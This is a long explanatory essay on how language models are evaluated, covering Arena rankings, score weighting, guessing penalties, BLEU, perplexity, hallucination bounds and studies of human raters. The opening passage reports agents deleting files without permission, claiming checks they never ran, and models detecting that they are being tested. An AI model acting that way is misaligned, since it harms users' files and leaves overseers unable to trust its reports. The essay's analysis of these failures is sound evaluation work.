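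Arena found that scores had improved from one generation of models to the next, and it named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the best. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had never run.

A user who trusts an agent's report of a finished check may well click "approve", so a vote is a poor way to catch this fault. The log can show that the agent never ran the check. The log also gives evidence of dishonesty without the neutral questions that MASK relies on, because the agent can consult the record of its own actions. This evidence isn't conclusive, since an agent may lose track during a long session and make a false claim by mistake. For its agent leaderboard, Arena reserves the word "bluffing" for cases where the agent could have disclosed that the work was incomplete but presented it as complete.

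Real sessions also give a model less evidence than a fixed test that it is being tested. In an announcement that IT之家 quotes, Arena gave this as a reason for its new role, saying that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. Arena also said that the world needed a neutral third party and that it had raised 200 million dollars from investors, but its neutrality is harder to establish because it sells to the developers it ranks.

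Experts can't mark the errors in millions of conversations, so separate scores on this scale tend to depend on language models as judges. These judges have faults, and splitting quality into ten scores doesn't help if the same unreliable judge supplies all ten. Arena reported in September that such judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. When Jahan and colleagues made small spelling changes to the answers, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by about 11%. They also found that preferences formed cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in 4.7% of the cases they tested with GPT-4o and 15.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

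### Someone still has to choose the weights

A person choosing a chatbot has to pick one, however many scores each chatbot has. If one model is better on every quality, the choice is easy. Otherwise, they have to decide how much helpfulness or style they would give up for more accuracy. If they follow a published ranking, its publisher has made that decision for them.

Suppose model A scores 80 for preference and 40 for factuality, while model B scores 60 and 80. In a weighted average, A wins by 70 to 65 if factuality has a weight of 25%, but B wins by 70 to 60 if it has a weight of 50%. The order changes when the weight passes one third, and there is no basis in the scores for choosing a weight above or below that.

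Arena's default weight is 25%, though it combines the votes and the checks in a Bradley-Terry model instead of averaging two scores. It says that at this weight a model that isn't factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard", and that a model that never states a falsehood but is otherwise unhelpful can't top it either. Both aims are sensible, but a range of other weights would also meet them.

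The same difficulty affects MQM, where five minor errors count as much as one major error. That may be reasonable for a hotel review, but in a patient's instructions a missing "not" is worse than any number of misplaced commas. Likewise, a good average on other signals can't make up for the harm an agent does by deleting someone's files. For faults of this kind, a minimum standard makes more sense than a weight, because it rules out any model that fails it, regardless of the model's other scores.

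People also differ in what they want. In HUMAINE, younger Americans ranked Magistral Medium first overall, but Americans aged 55 or over ranked it fifth and Britons of that age tenth. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Publishing the separate scores lets people apply their own weights, which is probably the best argument for this approach. But people can weight only the qualities that someone has measured. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that their list leaves out empathy, humour and creativity, so a user who cares about empathy would have to look at separate tests of emotional skill.

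### When an accuracy test rewards guessing

Even a test of one quality involves a decision about weights. Tests usually give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of doubt, so a model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues criticise this marking for rewarding guesses.

Now suppose that each wrong answer costs k points. A guess is worth

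$$p - k(1-p)$$

on average, which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of three points, it should be more than 75% sure.

Take a test of 100 questions. A model knows the answers to 60 and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40, so if it guesses, it gets 10 more right and 30 wrong:

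| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if it guesses | Score if it says "I don't know" to 40 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 60 |
| One third of a point | 60 | 60 |
| 1 point | 40 | 60 |
| 3 points | −20 | 60 |

Without a penalty, the model that makes up 30 false answers scores ten points higher than an equally knowledgeable model that makes up none. A penalty of one third of a point per false answer removes the advantage, and with any larger penalty, guessing lowers the score.

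Kalai and colleagues recommend that a test's instructions state the penalty for a wrong answer, which determines how confident a model should be before it answers. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A wrong answer in a pub quiz does little harm, but someone whose dog has eaten raisins is much better off with "I don't know, call a vet" than with a confident guess that the dog will be fine. It is therefore sensible for a model to answer the quiz freely and be cautious about the dog.

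Kalai and colleagues also argue against relying on extra tests for made-up facts, which directly challenges the idea of simply adding a score for each quality. If a developer wants a model to do well on ten accuracy tests that reward guessing and one honesty test that penalises it, training the model to guess may still be the better strategy. They therefore want to change how the established accuracy tests are marked.

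## Whether BLEU and perplexity can register a falsehood

Unlike an accuracy test, BLEU and perplexity do not compare an answer with the facts. Calculating BLEU requires only an output and a reference, and calculating perplexity requires only a text and the probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens.

Suppose the fluent true answer about raisins is the reference. The fluent false answer shares 14 of its 17 words and most of its longer word sequences with the reference, so its BLEU score is 0.75. The clumsy true answer shares no two-word sequence with the reference and scores 0. If the person who wrote the reference had believed raisins were harmless and written the false answer instead, the false answer would score 1 and the fluent true one 0.75. BLEU can penalize a falsehood only when its wording differs from that of a reference that happens to be true.

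Neither BLEU nor perplexity compares an answer with what the model treats as true, so neither measures honesty. A lie and a sincere mistake in the same words have the same BLEU score, and the same perplexity under any outside model. If each chatbot scored its own answer, the perplexities might differ, but they would show only how likely each chatbot was to write those words. If training has taught a model to reassure people, a reassuring lie may be very probable and so have low perplexity.

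### Rare words and stock sentences

The truth of a sentence often depends on a name, a date or a dose, and many of these are rare words. In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) tested how much rare words affect BLEU scores. They used COCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each. For each photograph, they treated one caption as a system's output and scored it against the other four. They then damaged the captions in various ways, including masking, which replaces a word with a marker for an unknown word.

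| Change to the captions | Share of words changed | BLEU (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 19.96 |
| Masking words that were rare in the training captions | 1.44% | 19.80 |
| Replacing "woman" with "man" | 0.54% | 19.63 |
| Masking content words at random | 16.7% | 13.63 |
| Masking "a" | 16.7% | 9.20 |

Masking every rare word lowered the score by only 0.16 points. People seldom choose the same rare word for the same photograph, so these words probably produced few matches even before masking. Changing every woman to a man made many captions false and lowered the score by a third of a point. A drop that small could easily be noise, according to Lavie and colleagues' estimates for translation systems. Removing "a" lowered the score more than removing the same number of content words, although readers can understand a caption without it.

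BERTScore, which compares meanings, did better on that last point because removing the content words lowered it further. But replacing "woman" with "man" lowered it only from 0.551 to 0.549.

Captions of everyday photographs contain few names or numbers, and Caglayan and colleagues did not test names or numbers separately. Masking a word removes information but asserts nothing false. Only the change from "woman" to "man" tested falsehoods, and it involved a common word.

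The researchers also searched for the one sentence that would earn the highest BLEU score if a system submitted it for every item in a test. For MSVD, a collection of short video clips, that sentence was "A man is playing". It scored 30.6, almost two thirds of the best real system's 47.9, although it must be false of many clips. In a test of everyday conversation, answering every remark with "Where do you want to go?" scored 3.8, compared with 4.5 for an ordinary trained system and 6.2 for the best one. On Japanese captions for the COCO photographs, a single sentence about a person skiing scored 16.3, while a system that wrote captions in English and translated them scored 12.7.

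MSVD was the most extreme case. It has up to 41 references for each clip, so a stock phrase has many chances to match. The best stock sentence for the English COCO captions scored only 9.1, while a real system scored 34.4. Any developer who read a few outputs would also notice the trick. But a system can also gain BLEU points by writing what people typically say about such pictures, whether or not it is true of this one, and that could be harder to spot. On COCO, human captions scored 19.5 against other people's captions, and a captioning system scored 30.3.

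### One wrong bit in a long copy

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, so one serious error in a long text has little effect on it. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that models of a common type must make some errors of this kind if they are confident enough elsewhere. They studied a copying task, in which the prompt is a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop mark, and the model has to write the same string again. The model always writes whichever symbol it gives the higher probability. The proof covers transformers, the design behind most language models, as long as they use one of the usual methods of keeping track of word order. It goes as follows:

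1. Suppose the model confidently copies a string of 0s, however long it is.
2. Change one 0 to a 1. An earlier theorem shows that these models give almost identical probabilities for two strings of the same length if the strings end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of their bits. Once the string is long enough, one bit is a small enough share.
3. When the model has to copy the changed string, it therefore writes all 0s again, which is wrong.
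4. The error adds one large surprise to the total. That surprise has an upper limit, because the proof assumes software that never lets a probability reach zero. Dividing a limited amount by an ever greater length brings it towards zero.

For example, suppose that in a string of 1,000 bits, the model gives the correct bit a probability of 0.999 everywhere except at the changed bit, where it gives 0.001. Its average surprise is 0.0079, so its perplexity is 1.008. For the string that it copies perfectly, the perplexity is 1.001.

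Veličković and colleagues saw this pattern in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, when they asked it to copy strings of 0s with and without a 1 at the end. As the strings grew longer, the perplexities for the two kinds of string moved closer together, while the model's chance of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The results were noisy, partly because Gemma sometimes stopped early.

The theorem is about copying, but its last step applies to any long text. A medicine leaflet with one wrong dose among a thousand predictable words could have almost the same perplexity as the correct leaflet. LongPPL, a 2025 variant of perplexity, averages over far fewer tokens, and Veličković and colleagues think it might avoid this problem.

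### When the more accurate model has the worse score

Perplexity can also rank models wrongly when there is only one token to predict and nothing to average away. Suppose every question has two possible answers. A model is right in a share *a* of cases, and it always gives its chosen answer the same probability, 1 − γ. Its surprise is −ln(1 − γ) when it is right and −ln γ when it is wrong, so the logarithm of its perplexity is

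$$-a\ln(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\ln\gamma$$

Three cases show how accuracy and confidence interact:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| B | 85% | 99% | 0.70 |
| B with its confidence lowered | 85% | 85% | 0.42 |

B is right more often than A but has a worse score, because each of its errors carries a penalty of 4.6, compared with 1.6 for each of A's. At 99% confidence, B would need an accuracy of about 89% to match A's score. Too little confidence can also give a more accurate model a worse score. A model with 80% accuracy and 60% confidence scores 0.59, which is worse than the 0.56 of a model with 75% accuracy and 75% confidence.

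Real models don't have the same confidence in every answer, so Veličković and colleagues tested how often perplexity misleads in practice. They trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to judge whether each contained an odd or even number of 1s, a problem known as parity. They saved a copy of the model every 100 steps and compared the copies' perplexity with a standard accuracy score. On new strings of familiar lengths the correlation was −0.94, so lower perplexity almost always meant better answers. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive. The copy with the most correct answers on the long strings was among the most confident but had one of the worst perplexities, so a developer choosing by perplexity would have rejected it.

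Parity is a deliberately hard test, since transformers are known to have trouble extending it to longer strings. But developers are most likely to rely on perplexity when they can't easily check the answers, which is often the case with unfamiliar material.

A defender of perplexity can reply that B deserves its bad score. Someone who trusted its 99% confidence would check almost none of its answers, and 15 in every 100 would be wrong. A's 80% confidence accurately indicates how often its answers need checking. Conveying real uncertainty is part of honesty, and log loss, as a proper scoring rule, is designed to penalise misplaced confidence, which an accuracy score does not measure.

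This is a good reply as far as calibration goes. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that simple adjustments can calibrate a finished predictor and also lower its loss. If B kept all its answers but reduced its confidence to 85%, it would score 0.42 and beat A. The wrong ranking therefore reflects a real fault in B, which its developer can fix without changing any answers.

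But calibrated probabilities don't make a model's statements honest. A model could be right to be 85% sure that raisins are dangerous and still tell the owner that they are harmless. Also, the parity problem had a mathematically correct answer, but on ordinary text, log loss rewards a model for predicting a misconception that people often repeat.

### Less factual text with lower perplexity

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) also compares perplexity with the truth of what models write. It studies differential privacy, a method of training models on confidential data such as medical records. The method limits each passage's influence on the model and adds random noise, which makes it hard for anyone to recover a particular record. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000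 Wikipedia articles, with and without this protection. Some of the articles were newer than anything in GPT-J's pretraining data.

They then gave each version the titles of new articles and had it write the text. An automatic tool called FactScore split each text into small claims and checked them against the real article. On science topics, the real articles supported 56% of the ordinary model's claims and just under 54% of the private models' claims. On AI topics, the figures were 38% for the ordinary model, 34% for the model with weaker privacy and 32% for the one with stronger privacy. When the title was "AlphaEvolve", a Google system that designs algorithms, the ordinary model correctly described it as an AI model but got its use wrong. Both private models described it as a video game. One repeatedly mentioned the game's two types of enemies, and the other named an invented company as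 its developer.

Yet on the science topics, the private model's text often had the lower perplexity. Across all the texts on these topics, Ramesh and colleagues found that lower perplexity did not predict greater accuracy. This fits what Macocco and colleagues found about fluency, since text that is easy to predict may be generic or repetitive.

The differences in accuracy were small, and FactScore agreed only modestly with the human annotators who checked a sample of the AI articles. But the annotators also found the ordinary model more accurate. Among the articles with higher FactScores, they rated its claims 0.51 for truth on average and the private model's 0.43. The study measured the perplexity of the models' own writing, so it doesn't show that perplexity on human text would have ranked the models wrongly too.

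### Why a good predictor makes some facts up

Some falsehoods result from good prediction itself. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the bound on false birthdays. Their example of a fact without a pattern is that a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They made the conditions as favourable to the model as they could, assuming error-free training text and an unchanging world.

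If the training text contains 1,000 reports of people's lunches and 500 of them occur only once, about half of all future lunch reports should be new. This follows from a rule, going back to Alan Turing, that the share of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. A calibrated model must therefore give about half its probability to reports absent from the training text. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false, and for every lunch that somebody ate there are a vast number that nobody ate. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to false reports, which will make up about half of the lunch reports the model generates.

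In general, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{rate of false facts} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small terms}$$

The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as plausible falsehoods outnumber the facts. Only a miscalibrated model can go far below the bound.

Kalai and colleagues later extended this result to questions and to answers of "I don't know", in a paper that also explains why pretraining keeps miscalibration low. If a model gives too little probability, on the whole, to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities up would lower its loss, so training that minimises loss tends to correct the error. Training that lowers perplexity therefore pushes the model towards a state in which it must invent some facts.

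Ramesh and colleagues tested how miscalibration affects falsehoods in a very simple language model with 25,000 possible statements about who ate what and where, of which 2,000 counted as true. Duplicating some of the training facts ten times made the model overconfident about them, and it produced slightly fewer false statements, though the improvement was uneven. Adding random noise also made the model miscalibrated, but it shifted probability to false statements, so the model produced more of them. Miscalibration reduces falsehoods only if the extra confidence goes to true statements.

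The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that models will always make things up. Their argument gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that the training text repeats many times. They also observe that post-training reduces false statements but makes models less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues add that a system could avoid false statements entirely by answering from a database and a calculator and otherwise saying "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements.

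### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

Real training text, unlike Kalai and Vempala's, contains many errors. *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced 817 questions written to draw out "imitative falsehoods", meaning false answers that are likely in the training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave a true but unhelpful reply about mirrors. The largest version's answer was that you would have seven years of bad luck.

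The best model tested on the TruthfulQA benchmark answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same type. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. Since larger models usually predict text better, the models with lower perplexity probably gave more false answers to these questions.

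The scoring and the choice of questions may explain some of that trend. "No comment" counted as truthful, and the smaller models gave less informative answers, which leave less room for error. The researchers had also dropped many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right. But GPT-Neo/J showed a similar trend, although the researchers had not selected questions against it. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models answered more truthfully.

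A multiple-choice version tested more directly whether models give higher probability to true answers than to false ones. A model's score was the probability it gave to the true answers divided by the total it gave to the true and false answers. No model did significantly better than random guessing, and the larger ones again did worse.

These results are now out of date, because most of the models had received only pretraining. Post-training, of which InstructGPT was an early example, has since become standard, and Kalai and colleagues report that it has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The pessimistic forecast for larger InstructGPT models considered only size, not better training methods. "TruthfulQA" had recommended training with objectives other than imitating web text, and progress came largely from doing so. A modern chatbot's better answers about mirrors are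 therefore not evidence that lower perplexity corrects misconceptions.

### Better prediction and factual recall

Defenders of perplexity would expect the improvement on ordinary trivia, since predicting varied text well requires knowledge of many facts. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found a nearly linear relationship between models' average benchmark scores and how well they predicted text. The relationship held for tests of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics.

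Qin and colleagues found a similar link using trivia questions from TriviaQA. Their models were too small to get many of the answers right, so they measured how much probability each model gave the correct answer. They averaged this measure over TriviaQA and other hard tests and plotted it against loss on ordinary text. All the models fell on a single curve, as they did for average accuracy on other tests.

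A score based on the probability a model assigns to the correct answer is a form of perplexity, so some agreement was likely. But it also shows that perplexity can measure factual knowledge, provided someone first chooses text that is true and hard to predict without knowing the facts. The formula stays the same, and the information about truth comes from the person who checked the answers.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models on more than 8,900 references to scholarly works, which an automatic system verified. Recall was better for larger models and for topics more common in their training data. These two factors explained 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within single families. Neither factor is perplexity, but larger models usually have a lower loss, so the result indirectly supports the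 defenders. It also fits Kalai and Vempala's argument that most references occur too often in training text for the theorem to apply, and their suggestion that limited model capacity is another possible cause of invented references.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* showed in its fine-tuning results that the link between loss and test performance can be weaker among models of the same size. But those tests measured reasoning, and recall of facts might have followed the loss more closely.

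Even a perfect correlation across models wouldn't show whether a particular sentence is true. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested perplexity on individual statements, using 48,680 short true and false claims in eight languages and models with up to 14 billion parameters. A randomly chosen true claim had lower perplexity than a randomly chosen false one 72% of the time in English, 56% in Hindi and 64% on average, where chance would give 50%. Perplexity is therefore some evidence of whether a simple claim is true, at least in English, but far too weak to rely on.

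Perplexity is hard to use as a test of truth, largely because a true claim can have a high perplexity if it contains unusual words. Srey and colleagues reduced this problem by calculating the probability of each claim twice, once after a phrase introducing a true statement and once after a phrase introducing a false one. Suppose an obscure claim has a probability of two in a trillion after the first phrase and one in a trillion after the second. Both probabilities are tiny because the words are rare, but the claim is twice as probable after the first phrase. If true and false claims are equally common, this ratio implies a 67% chance that the claim is true. In practice, the researchers also adjusted for length and averaged over several wordings of the phrases.

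Comparing the two probabilities raised the figure to 78% in English and 69% on average, about as good as asking the models directly whether each claim was true. It also gave much better calibrated probabilities than perplexity, although perplexity was at a disadvantage because the researchers had to rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The comparison comes closer to a test of honesty because it gives some evidence of what the model treats as true. But it worked less well on post-trained models, averaging 65% in their usual chat format, which is how most people use them, compared with 74% for pretrained models.

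## Whether raters prefer attractive answers that are wrong

A person rating an answer can check whether it is true, which neither BLEU nor perplexity measures. Critics of preference scores argue that raters seldom check, and so reward fluent, long or confident answers even when they are wrong. If so, a high Arena rating might partly reflect how plausible a model's mistakes are.

The criticism that raters prefer attractive wrong answers could mean that they notice an error but like the answer better in other ways, or that they never notice the error. A dog owner might vote for a fluent answer that says raisins are safe for dogs because they value fluency over accuracy, or because they don't know that raisins are poisonous to dogs. Clearer instructions might change what raters value, but raters who miss errors need more time, more knowledge or a way to check facts. Most experiments record only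 which answer people chose, so the best clues to why they chose it come from comparing different raters and different kinds of error.

### An experiment with deliberate errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, asked people to compare answers whose faults they had planned in advance. They used 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and left out mathematics, coding and creative writing so that anyone could judge the answers. GPT-4 wrote twelve answers to each question. Six were about 100 words long:

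- a correct answer
- an answer with one minor factual error
- an answer with about three minor errors
- an answer with about three major errors
- a correct answer with spelling mistakes
- a correct answer with grammatical mistakes

The other six were of the same kinds but only about 50 words long. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited those in which GPT-4 had not followed its instructions.

The minor errors were mainly invented names and wrong numbers, and the major ones were false facts and bad advice. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a supposed combination of flute-playing and yoga.

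Judges compared each answer with each of the other eleven answers to the same question twice, once with it on the left and once on the right. With 40 questions and 12 answers to each, that makes 40 × 12 × 11 = 5,280 comparisons. 377 American workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged all of them. They could declare a tie, and had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Twenty people whom Wu and Aji call experts judged 200 of the comparisons, spending about two minutes on each. They were not specialists in the topics, but each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, also acted as judges.

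Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, with every kind of answer starting at 1,000. These are eight of the twelve:

| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Three minor errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Three major errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 |
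| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Three major errors and short | 937 | 832 | 710 |

The crowd liked the full correct answers best. These led the full answers with major errors by 66 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 59%, with a tie counting as half a win. But the answers with major errors led the short correct ones by 55 points, a win rate of 58%, and were about level with the ungrammatical ones. If the raisin answers followed the same pattern, raters would split about evenly between the clumsy true answer and the fluent false one.

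Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its crowd rating by 121 points, while introducing three major errors lowered it by only 66. The same changes lowered its expert rating by 133 and 270 points. The two groups therefore disliked short answers about equally and differed mainly in how much they penalised errors. Based on the experts' ratings, the full correct answer would beat the one with major errors 83% of the time, and the short correct answer would beat it 69% of the time.

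The experts' ratings are much less certain than the crowd's, because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 expert comparisons, against 880 for the crowd. An expert rating could easily be off by 60 points. A 270-point gap is too large to be chance, but the 137-point gap between the short correct answers and the answers with major errors is less certain. The crowd's ratings also contain some noise. The crowd rated short answers with one minor error at 1,002, above short answers with no errors.

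At both lengths, the crowd rated correct answers above answers with major errors, so these results don't suggest that it liked errors. Its ratings all fell between 921 and 1,091, a narrow range that Wu and Aji interpret as indecision. Agreement between the crowd and the experts was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A reader could doubt the advice about coffee and Floga without looking anything up, so many of the workers probably didn't read very closely.

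GPT-4 erred differently, rating full answers with three minor errors above short correct ones, and full answers with three major errors above ungrammatical correct ones. Wu and Aji read its explanations and found that it sometimes chose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one even after detecting the errors. The experiment's clearest case of a judge choosing an answer despite detecting its errors therefore comes from a model rather than a human rater. GPT-4 and Claude-1 are now very old models, so their ratings are a poor guide to how current models judge.

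The comparison with ungrammatical answers has become less important because current chatbots rarely make grammatical mistakes. Answer length still varies widely between chatbots, so the preference for long wrong answers over short correct ones is the more important result.

### Asking about accuracy separately

As a remedy, Wu and Aji proposed judging each pair of answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language, and calculating an Elo rating for each. This worked well with GPT-4 as the judge. In its overall judgments, short correct answers had an Elo rating of 1,096, below the 1,206 for full answers with three minor errors. When it judged accuracy alone, the short correct answers were rated higher, at 1,158 to 993.

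The crowd's ratings barely changed when it was asked about accuracy separately. It rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with major errors at 955. A separate question about accuracy helps a judge who noticed an error but gave it too little weight, as GPT-4 apparently did, but not one who missed the error.

Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the crowd's results either. When the workers judged language alone, they rated the ungrammatical answers at 991 and the correct ones at 1,036, although anyone fluent in English could have seen the mistakes. GPT-4 rated them at 560 and 1,415. The experts also penalised bad grammar much less than GPT-4 did, rating the answers at 992 and 1,109. Under the heading "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!", Wu and Aji concluded that evaluators should not rely on crowdworkers.

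*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also recommends separate ratings when an answer has both strengths and weaknesses. It argues that raters judging such answers form an opinion on the spot from whichever quality stands out. If a developer needs an overall judgment, it suggests telling raters how to weigh the qualities, for example to put accuracy before fluency. This would help raters who can see an error but don't know how much it should count, though by the same reasoning as before, it would probably do little for Wu and Aji's crowd raters.

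### Confident wording

Length is easy to measure and adjust for, as Arena does with style control, but confidence is harder to measure and may affect whether people notice an error. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied which errors lower people's ratings and which ones people miss.

The researchers collected 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Most came from four language models, and the rest were human-written references. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition or refusing a reasonable request. A different group rated the texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The researchers then predicted the ratings from the errors using Lasso regression, which sets the weight of any unhelpful predictor to zero.

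Six of the ten types of error lowered the ratings. Refusals had the largest effect, while factual errors and statements that misrepresented the material in the prompt had much smaller ones. The other four types, including harmful content and bad grammar, showed no effect, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the experiment had little chance to detect one.

Poor measurement may partly explain this result, as it may the low weight that Jahan and colleagues found. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and they agreed with one another less about factual errors than about any other type.

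The workers also showed signs of a halo effect, in which their general impression of a text affected their judgment of its accuracy. Some texts answered a different prompt from the one shown. The workers rightly gave these low marks for relevance, but they also marked them as less factual, even though answering the wrong prompt does not make a statement false.

In a second experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions that told models to write in an assertive, cautious, simple or complex way. Crowdworkers checked the answers for factual errors, with instructions to use Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused to respond:

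| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to the crowd | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |

If the researchers' figures are right, the crowd caught at most about a fifth of the faulty answers written without a special instruction, a tenth of the faulty assertive answers, and a little over half of the faulty cautious ones. The crowd also ranked the three kinds of answer by accuracy in the reverse of the researchers' order, so anyone relying on the crowd would have picked the assertive answers as the most accurate.

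The researchers' sample had roughly 60 answers for each instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers and doesn't show that asking for assertiveness makes models less accurate. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their annotations were not strictly unbiased. But the gap between their error rates and the crowd's is too wide for the small sample or possible bias to explain easily.

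Assertiveness correlated with rated quality (0.68). Hosking and colleagues point out that people may like assertive answers, or may describe answers they like as assertive. The instruction to be cautious also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and refusals may account for some of the low ratings.

The cautious instruction is also not a good test of how people respond to honest uncertainty, because models given it had to write as if they were unfamiliar with the topic, whatever they knew. When asked how to make sloe gin, one of Cohere's models replied that it didn't know much about it and explained how to make ordinary gin. Without the instruction, the same model had given a recipe. An evaluator who cared about honesty would also mark down the cautious reply.

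*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024) used conversations between real users and chatbots to compare people's preferences with those of 32 language models. People clearly disliked it when a chatbot admitted its limits. They were also less sensitive to errors and favoured answers that supported their own views, while advanced models put more emphasis on correctness. A chatbot that says "I don't know" may therefore lose votes to one that guesses, just as it scores worse on many accuracy tests.

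### Judging by form

Raters may rely on tone and grammar because these are easier to judge than facts. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 crowdworkers to read stories, news articles and recipes and say whether a person or a machine had written each one. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3, which is no better than guessing.

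The researchers then sorted the reasons given in 150 of the responses about GPT-3. Form, such as spelling, grammar or style, accounted for 47% of the reasons, and content for 25%. Some people took spelling mistakes as proof of a human author and others as proof of a machine. Advice to look for repetition and factual errors instead of bad grammar made no significant difference to accuracy. Practice on three examples with explanations helped most, but raised accuracy only to 55%.

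The results show that quick, untrained reading leaves much of the content unexamined, and that a few minutes of training doesn't change this very much. They don't show that people care more about spelling than truth, because the task was to recognise the author rather than choose the better text, and form may be a sensible place to look for signs of a machine.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found a case in which a change of style was enough to impress raters. They trained LLaMA, a pretrained model from Meta, on people's conversations with ChatGPT. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, 71 crowdworkers rated about 70% of the resulting model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

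The training had made LLaMA write like ChatGPT without giving it ChatGPT's knowledge. According to GPT-4, the share of LLaMA's answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter version's score fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. In one example, both chatbots explained the difference between two machine learning methods with an opening paragraph, a list and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, but LLaMA's was completely wrong.

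Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowdworkers without expertise or much time are easily deceived by style. This is probably right, but their main figures don't prove it, because the workers judged answers to one set of prompts and the accuracy scores came from another. On requests such as brainstorming or drafting a text, the imitation model may have been about as good as ChatGPT. It also followed instructions that the original LLaMA often ignored, an improvement that matters to users. And "equal or better" includes ties, which may only mean that a worker couldn't tell which answer was better.

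### 128,317 votes on Arena

The main evidence against a sweeping version of the criticism comes from people judging answers to their own questions. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 Arena votes on English conversations, covering answers from 105 models. The votes date from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. They used a newer language model, GLM 5.2, to score every answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, then estimated how accuracy, thirteen style features and which model wrote the answer affected people's choices.

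Accuracy had the largest effect. Suppose that two answers differ only in accuracy and length. For a voter with average tastes who doesn't reject both answers, the probability of choosing A over B is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A-V_B)}}, \qquad V = 0.39\,z - L(s)$$

Here z is the answer's length in standard deviations, and L(s) is the penalty for an accuracy score of s. The penalty is 0 for a perfect score of 10, 0.29 for a score of 7 and 1.3 for a score of 3.

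If A scores 7 and is one standard deviation longer than a perfect answer B, then V is higher for A by 0.39 − 0.29 = 0.10, and A has a 52% chance of winning. If A scores 3, the difference is 0.39 − 1.3 = −0.91, and its chance falls to 29%. The same calculation for other scores gives:

| Accuracy score | Penalty | Chance of beating a perfect answer of the same length | Chance if one standard deviation longer |
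|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 47% | 56% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 43% | 52% |
| 6 | 0.41 | 40% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 38% | 47% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 21% | 29% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 5% | 8% |

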